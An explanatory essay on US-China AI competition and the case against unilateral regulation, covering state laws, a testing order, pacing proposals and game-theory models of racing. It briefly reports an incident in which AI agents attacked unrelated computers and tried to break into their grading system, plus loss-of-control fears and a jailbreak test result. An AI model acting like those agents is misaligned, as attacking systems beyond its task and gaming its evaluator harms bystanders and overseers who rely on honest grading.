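# Would a Rival State Ignore AI Law? The United States, China and the Argument Against Unilateral Restraint

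## What does it mean to say that a rival would ignore a country's AI law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Most of those companies are American or Chinese. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the federal government has set up a voluntary testing scheme. Opponents of these and stronger measures often argue that China would not adopt similar ones and would use the delay to take the lead. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes competition with China as the constant refrain of opponents of AI regulation. Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington.

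The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out the argument in September 2026 as he often hears it, in four steps:

1. The United States must slow AI development before someone builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Thompson adds that many people in the AI industry who defend American strategy on these grounds begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

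Congress could pass a slowdown if it had the votes, so "cannot" in the second step must mean that slowing down alone would do the United States more harm than good. That claim needs its own support. Sheehan describes a broader objection than Thompson's. People who reason in Thompson's four steps fear losing control of AI and would slow down if they thought they could. Many opponents of regulation do not share that fear, and they cite China as a reason to reject almost any rule, including rules that would not slow anyone down.

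### Three meanings of "ignore"

Someone who says that China would ignore an American AI law may mean that the law does not bind Chinese companies, that Beijing would not adopt similar limits, or that Chinese companies would evade American laws aimed at them. Each claim needs different evidence.

Whether a law binds a company depends on jurisdiction. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A laboratory that trains a model in Hangzhou and sells it only in China therefore has no obligations under the act. A Chinese company that offers a model to New Yorkers may have some, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. That definition seems to cover even an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters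 anyone can download and run, provided that the model is large enough. Collecting a fine from a company with no American office could be difficult, however. American law therefore governs only some of what Chinese laboratories offer abroad and nothing they do at home. This alone proves little, because American rules on medicines also don't bind foreign factories that sell only in their own countries, and few people consider that a reason to have no such rules.

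The third step of Thompson's argument is a prediction that Beijing would not adopt similar limits. A government can decline to copy a foreign law and still regulate its own companies, as China does. It can also reject a slowdown in public and change its mind later. Evidence for or against the prediction has to come from Chinese policy and the history of other rivalries, not from the text of an American statute.

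Evasion concerns laws aimed at the rival, mainly export controls, which are national laws that forbid or license the sale of goods abroad. American controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and so to compute, the computing power (chips, data centres, electricity) that companies use to train, study and run AI models. A company that buys forbidden chips through a middleman in a third country ignores American law much as a smuggler does. Another concern is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, when American companies forbid their customers to do this. Evidence of smuggling or forbidden copying shows that Chinese companies want American chips and models, but it does not show what Beijing would do about a safety rule.

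### What the argument assumes

Laid out in full, the case against a law on these grounds has four premises:

- The law really slows American laboratories.
- Chinese laboratories do not slow down as well.
- The gap is small enough for Chinese laboratories to overtake.
- Being overtaken is worse than the harm that the law prevents.

All of them have to hold. If a law slows nobody, for instance, China's response to it doesn't affect who leads.

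The premise that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed is separate from the prediction that Beijing would not copy the law, because an American slowdown could also affect China through spillover. Spillover is the progress that a follower gains from the leader's work, through routes such as distillation, published research and open-weight models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment (making models act as people intend) and security. If a large part of Chinese progress comes from spillover, an American slowdown would slow China too, without any new Chinese law. If the part is small, China would carry on much as before.

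Whether the gap is small enough depends on both the size of the lead and the kind of delay. The lead is the number of months since the leading country's best model was as capable as the follower's best model is today. Suppose the lead is six months and the follower advances as fast as the leader did before any rule. A rule that holds every new model back for thirty days shortens the lead to five months, where it stays, because the delays don't add up from one model to the next. A rule that cuts the leader's pace of research by a quarter shortens the lead by three months every year, so the lead is gone after two years. The first rule may shorten the lead by less than a month, since the company can keep developing its next model while it waits to release the current one. Much of the public argument treats the two kinds of rule alike.

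Judging whether being overtaken is worse than the harm prevented requires estimating both harms. Someone who accepts the first of Thompson's steps has to compare second place with a machine beyond human control, and second place is not obviously worse. The comparison is easier for President Donald Trump. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he played down the need for government checks and said he did not want to cede the edge to China. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore reach the same conclusion, one because the danger from China looks enormous and the other because the danger from AI looks slight.

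### The laws in question

The premise that the law slows American laboratories is the easiest to check, because the legal texts are public. As of December 2026, the debate concerns three state laws, one executive order and proposals that no legislature has passed.

| Measure | Starts | Main content | Does it make a developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No |
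| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a registration every two years | Only until it has registered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much the same as New York, with yearly registration and a yearly outside audit | Only until it has registered |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Voluntary federal testing for up to 30 days | Only if it volunteers |
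| Pacing | No date | Slower growth of capabilities, with outside checks | Yes, by design |

California set the pattern for other states' AI laws. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later modifications. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

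The developer must also publish a report before or at the same time as it releases a new model, so the law imposes no waiting period. Every three months the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

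No official approves the model, and the company chooses its own risk thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most a fifth of one percent of a year's revenue for a company above the revenue line. The law could delay a developer in one way, by exposing it to the fine if it releases a dangerous model that its framework promised to hold back, but the developer decides what the framework promises. California's legislators wrote in the statute that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and gave inconsistent reporting as the reason to make them compulsory.

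New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, says the changes bring it closer to California's law. The New York act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines, up to $3 million for a repeated violation. It also bans developers from operating without a current registration, but this is not in substance a licence, since a developer registers by filing its names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

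Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American requirement for outside audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the auditor checks the company's compliance with the framework requirements and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit is yearly and covers the company's conduct, so a company does not have to wait for one before releasing a new model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers already complying with the other two laws should expect no significant new spending for more than a year. This is a law firm's estimate of compliance costs and not a measurement of research speed, but a law that hardly changes the compliance budget is unlikely to change who leads in AI.

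### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The argument figured in an actual decision on the federal measure. In the spring of 2026 bankers and officials grew alarmed at how well new models, above all Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, could find security holes in software. The White House drafted an executive order, a directive from the president to federal agencies, that would have let developers submit their strongest models for government testing before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), citing the New York Times, put the proposed window at between 14 and 90 days. The scheme was voluntary, whereas President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump repealed on his first day back in office, had required companies to share safety test results.

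On 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump postponed an executive order on AI. According to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, he said that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The longest test window fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the consultations. Trump had said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, so it is unclear whether the shorter window persuaded him to sign.

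The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defence. The 30-day window ends when a model is released to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together for early access. The public may therefore wait somewhat longer than the month that news reports described. A clause states that the section authorises no mandatory licence or permit, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part.

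Even the discarded draft would have done little to reduce the American lead. If every American developer had volunteered and the government had used all 90 days each time, public releases would have come three months late, but the companies could have continued their internal research. That delay might matter if the lead is very short, but it is much smaller than the slowdown in Thompson's four steps.

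### Pacing

Pacing comes much closer to that slowdown. It means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026. Anton Leicht and Scott Singer, both of the Carnegie Endowment, link the timing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors, speeding up progress. In their *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht says that researchers increasingly find their models helping them to build better ones, while safety measures keep failing.

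Before that could happen, according to Leicht, the companies would need to agree on what to limit, which might be model capabilities, the use of compute, or the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. They would then need a way to check one another. Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators in each company, with access to its unreleased models, logs and internal messages. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers to such cooperation, write the agreed standard into law and try to extend it abroad.

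None of this had become law by the September debate. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump rejected a slowdown and that Congress was divided and inactive. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering.

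Leicht also argues that if one major American developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains. American companies therefore face a version of the problem that Thompson's four steps describe between countries. A federal statute could solve this problem at home by binding the company that refuses, but it could not bind a laboratory in China. Supporters of pacing therefore have to answer the objection about China directly, while supporters of publishing safety frameworks do not.

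## Why do people argue that the United States must stay ahead of China?

The objection to slowing down is strong only if it matters who leads in AI. American officials, AI companies and scholars give several reasons for thinking it does, and those reasons support different policies. Some weigh against almost any regulation. Others support a slowdown, but only once the United States is far enough ahead.

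### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. If they are right, AI is a contest for a single prize. Any rule that causes delay then puts that prize at risk, and no ordinary benefit of regulation could make up for losing it.

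The idea was guiding policy well before that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces it through statements by officials and companies. In January 2025 Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in July the White House published the plan that followed, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and warned that authoritarian regimes were using stolen AI for surveillance and war. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Leading Democrats also want the United States ahead, but argue that good safeguards would help it stay there.

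None of these statements explains how a lead in AI would decide everything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered an explanation in June 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expected recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Whoever had it would hold "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and a dictatorship could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. Aschenbrenner added that every month of lead would also matter for safety, because two evenly matched rivals would drop all caution, while a country well ahead could give up some of its lead to make its systems safe. This argument justifies racing now as a way to make slowing down possible later, and AI companies have since developed it much further.

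### A lead to spend on safety

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives three reasons for the United States to stay ahead of China. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that limit. It also expects armies to turn new models into weapons within weeks. Finally, it argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

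Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind while Chinese industry and the army adopt them faster. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would go best in the first world. It also rejects Trump's description of the competition as a race, which it says wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

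Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one, noting that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country's companies would lose control of a model, and the incident that most alarmed Anthropic's chief executive happened at an American company.

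That incident, at OpenAI, is one of two reasons for a slowdown that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives in his September essay. A swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. His other reason is that recursive self-improvement has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

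- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators in each company check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has bound itself to this step alone.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sinha explains that they would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
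- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By Sinha's account, Amodei lists four levels, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them, run the same risks with less care, and be able to dominate democracies militarily. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind. On those figures, the United States could slow down by about half a year at most unless China slowed too, so Amodei also wants to widen the lead with chip controls and measures against distillation.

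Sinha objects that the essay calls for the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the lead grows because China slows down, but they conflict if American companies speed up, especially by having AI build AI, which Amodei wants to restrain.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable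 precautions. He backs three bills to restrain China, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei thus treats the American lead as a reason to regulate now, whereas Trump treats it as a reason not to.

### From a few months to dominance

Trump, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all assume that a lead in models can become power over other countries. If an American company built a model that no Chinese company could match for seven months, several more things would have to happen before the United States dominated China. The same conditions would apply if China were ahead.

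The country with the best model has to turn it into usable power before its rival catches up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei skips this step. Military drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units, and a better model supplies none of these. China may also use AI in more factories and vehicles while the United States has the best model. Anthropic itself accepts that faster adoption could make up for a weaker model.

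Its best evidence for quick gains comes from cybersecurity. After gaining early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure. A lead of months can therefore matter a great deal while it lasts, and Firefox's repairs will remain after Chinese models reach the same level. But this is an advantage in one field, far short of military domination.

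For a lead in AI to be decisive, the rival's defences would also have to fail. China has nuclear weapons, so conventional or economic superiority would not let another country dictate to it. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile shield that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons offers limited support, because the United States alone had them from 1945 to 1949 and neither stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb nor forced it out of eastern Europe.

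The argument also requires the lead to last. Abiri argues that AI leads vanish within months, and cites the Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, where the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are old, and users may only slightly prefer a model that is much better at hard tasks. China could also copy every American advance within seven months and still remain seven months behind. Abiri's evidence does show that any single capability soon spreads, so a country can't expect to keep one to itself permanently.

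Recursive self-improvement is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a lasting one. If AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more researchers and experiments, and so pull further ahead. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds in this way. But the same advantage may weaken the case against regulation. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and considers this, rather than a lead of a few months in research, its real edge. Because a slowdown in research would not take the chips away, he thinks the United States could pace its research and keep that edge.

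Finally, the leader has to keep control of the AI it builds, and the rival must not stop the leader from building it. Bauschard asks why an AI powerful enough to make factories, armies and alliances irrelevant would still obey the American government. He also cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over AI soon, because both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

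None of the officials and company leaders quoted here has worked through all these conditions. The belief that a lead of several months would bring lasting dominance rests mainly on a forecast about superintelligence.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, an AI governance institute, asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how large it should be. None had a clear answer, but she concluded from the policies they favoured that their implied answer was "the larger, the better". Anthropic is a rare exception in giving a figure, 12 to 24 months, but it presents this as a lead within reach and does not say that American companies should slow down once they have it.

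Without a figure for how large a lead is enough, the promise to slow down later is hard to test. Someone can say that slowing down is too risky if the lead shrinks and still not safe if it grows. Qian expects the idea of getting ahead first to be used permanently against rules on the speed of AI development. She thinks the idea is driven more by anxiety than by measurement, since evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind while commentators kept announcing that China was catching up.

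Those commentators often point to China's talent, electricity and data. Qian accepts that China has plenty of each but doubts that it could turn them into a lead during an American slowdown.

Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so reports of star researchers going home to China are misleading. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and a chip shortage limits their researchers' experiments. But the retention figures cover only people who had already moved to the United States, so they are little evidence about the researchers whom DeepSeek and others train in China.

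China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person. The chip shortage is a better argument, because a data centre needs a large local supply of power, so the national average matters little.

Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and large Chinese platforms keep their data from outsiders and from one another, so companies in both countries train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet data. Progress also depends less and less on raw text. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model with specialised data, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. China's industry for producing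 such data is much younger than the American one.

### Is China racing?

People also argue for staying ahead because they believe China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and has called the race narrative "the most dangerous fiction", concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely created and promoted this view of China. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public signs that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has loosened its own chip controls, which is odd for a government in a race for survival.

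Abiri's evidence shows that China is clearly competing in AI. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and a Chinese computer scientist described AI in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. In 2023 China also dropped a plan to make companies obtain a licence before offering generative AI, partly, in Abiri's view, to avoid slowing its industry. But speeches about chips and factories do not show whether China is racing towards superintelligence.

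The distinction matters for the budget argument. If China mainly wants useful products and chips of its own, a modest American slowdown gives it a commercial opening, but the military domination Amodei fears would require much more. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that China could start racing for superintelligence if American talk convinced it that the United States was doing so.

### Racing as the danger

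Other critics grant that the United States and China are rivals but argue that racing would leave both worse off. Abiri calls the present approach the "Regulation Sacrifice". He denies that leads last, that rules slow companies down substantially, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away. Without rules, he argues, cyberattacks and disinformation spread in the near term, more people then get help with biological weapons, and in the long run companies deploy systems that nobody can control. He adds that good regulation can help industry, as environmental standards did for carmakers. That comparison supports laws about testing and disclosure but gives little support to pacing, which is meant to slow companies down.

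Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race to human-level AI and beyond, the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the technology. Much of their criticism concerns Aschenbrenner's plan to race first and impose safety afterwards. The plan works only if China does nothing while it falls behind, and then either accepts American terms or can be overthrown with tolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government with superintelligence would put safety first and would not use its power against its own citizens. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who compare the mood to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

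One of their own points, though, supports the people they criticise. They argue that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, because a single unsafe superintelligence could be a catastrophe for everyone. American restraint would then not protect Americans from a careless Chinese laboratory, which is close to what Amodei fears. They propose joint safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to do it safely, even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

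### What the speakers stand to gain

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and government support for exports of American AI would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Sinha mentions that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is some evidence that the company has not captured the government.

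Other companies have cited competition with China when asking for fewer rules. In submissions to the government in March 2025, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could undermine national security, while Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Technology companies used this tactic before frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The industry's interests also differ. Chip controls help Anthropic but hurt Nvidia, which expected the 2025 restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter.

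Abiri thinks politicians also benefit from describing AI as a race, because a race is easier to explain than the trade-offs of regulation. He teaches at a law school of Peking University, but he criticizes both Beijing and Washington.

Interests like these don't make an argument wrong, but they are a reason to look at what people do as well as what they say. Sinha writes that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI phoned Trump and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. In September Musk posted "Dario is right", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay the same weekend, but none of the three named a rate of progress he would accept.

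## When does game theory predict that a rival will race?

The prediction that China would race while the United States held back often rests on an idea from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The idea is that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though each would prefer that both slow down. This conclusion depends on how the governments rank the possible outcomes.

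### One changed number

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing and holding back, without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

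If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the United States a higher number in both cases, and the same numbers apply to China. So both race and each gets 2, though each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the value of racing against a rival that holds back falls from 5 to 3, racing is still the better reply to racing, but restraint becomes the better reply to restraint. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. If China holds back with probability p, American restraint is worth 4p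 on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice if p is above 2/3. An American government that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would prefer that both countries hold back.

The difference matters most if one country moves first. Suppose Congress limited American companies and Beijing could see that they complied. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would do better by racing, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4, as opponents of regulation predict. In the assurance game, it would do better by holding back, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

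### Which beliefs lead to which game

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and trace it to four beliefs: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every mental task, is feasible soon; whoever controls it can dominate everyone else; a country's security therefore depends on who gets it first; and a rival is already racing or soon will be. They tell readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their size. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, but the 2/3 in the assurance game also depends on the sizes.

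Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, turn beliefs like these into a formula in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each country develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. Each has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance, x, is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for loss of control, new weapons or war.

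Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from the danger, c, is 1 and in an assurance game if it is 3.

Someone who believes in a decisive advantage thinks that A is far above B. Someone who fears losing control of AI thinks that c is large. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and he rates the danger as low, so with his payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expected to profit as a fast follower would put B close to A and see little reason to race. According to Chorzempa, Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers.

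The prediction also depends on how much the law slows developers. If a law hardly slows anyone, as with California's duty to publish a safety framework, x stays close to one half. A rival that ignores the law then gains almost nothing, and even a small danger outweighs the gain. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the law slows developers substantially, as a pacing rule would.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster has to be before building superintelligence alone is worse, on average, than neither side building it. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If someone does, the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both lose D. Building alone is therefore the worse choice once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold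 is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times worse, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times worse.

The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint on AI cannot work like nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Under the formula, the threshold can be far lower, but his worry about secrecy still holds, because a government that distrusts its rival still races in an assurance game. The estimate of W is also open to dispute. One reader replied that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age, which would make winning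 worth far more to that leader than to the country.

### When a shared danger cancels out

In both models, racing is the better response to a racing rival almost no matter how severe the danger is. In the RAND model, a single reckless country imposes the whole cost c on both, so a cautious country bears it anyway and gives up part of its chance to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for companies deciding when to deploy AI. If a catastrophe would harm all of them equally and one company's waiting doesn't make it less likely, the harm doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting, and each company races even when it expects a negative payoff.

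This is the best theoretical support for the claim that the United States can't slow down alone. It depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a careless American project made catastrophe more likely even while China was racing, that would be a reason for restraint, and a large enough increase in risk would make restraint the best choice whatever China did. The LessWrong author makes this point about a case in which the loser's AI can also escape control. Abraham and colleagues list extra danger from a second racer as one change that would alter their game.

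Being ahead can also change the calculation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. Pausing removes that risk but lowers the country's chance of winning. A pausing country can still win, so the pause is more like careful development than a full stop. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is a multiple of that.

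When two rivals are equal, the winner takes the whole prize and luck plays a small part, the model's formulas imply that both race if the loss from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds change if one rival is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. If the loss is then between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of victory, the follower races, but the leader still does better by pausing because it would win 62% of the time anyway, and win safely. Above 3.6 the follower pauses too. A country well ahead can therefore have good reason to hold back even if its rival ignores its example, provided that its lead survives the pause.

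Roussel and colleagues base the 15%, which is a judgement, on expert surveys whose answers vary widely. They also argue that governments take the danger increasingly seriously, but one sign they cite is the Biden order that Trump repealed.

### Choosing again every month

The United States and China choose repeatedly, so either one can lose the other's restraint tomorrow by racing today. A country that chose only once would not face its rival's response. If the two countries played the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoff of 5 for racing alone, every month, each could use a simple strategy called tit for tat. It would hold back at first and then do whatever it last saw the other side do. Tit for tat is a strict form of reciprocity, which means answering restraint with restraint and a breach with a breach.

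Suppose the United States plays tit for tat but needs k months to notice that China is cheating. If China starts racing and never stops, it gets 5 a month until the United States notices and 2 a month from then on. If it had held back, it would have received 4 a month throughout. Cheating therefore gains China 1 in each of the first k months and loses it 2 in every month after that.

Future months usually count for less than the present one. Let d be the weight that China gives to next month compared with this month, so that a payoff k months away has the weight d^k. Adding up the gains and losses, China does at least as well by holding back if

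d^k ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

With d = 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after ten months and 0.31 after eleven, so restraint can last if the United States notices cheating within ten months.

Tit for tat fails when detection is slow, because the punishment comes too late to outweigh the gain. If China's cheating goes undetected for a year, it keeps twelve months of extra payoff, and the losses that follow are discounted to 28% of their full value. Mistakes also undermine tit for tat. If one country races for a month because it wrongly thinks the other has cheated, the other will race in response, and the two can keep taking turns punishing each other. Both problems are worse for AI than for planes or missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

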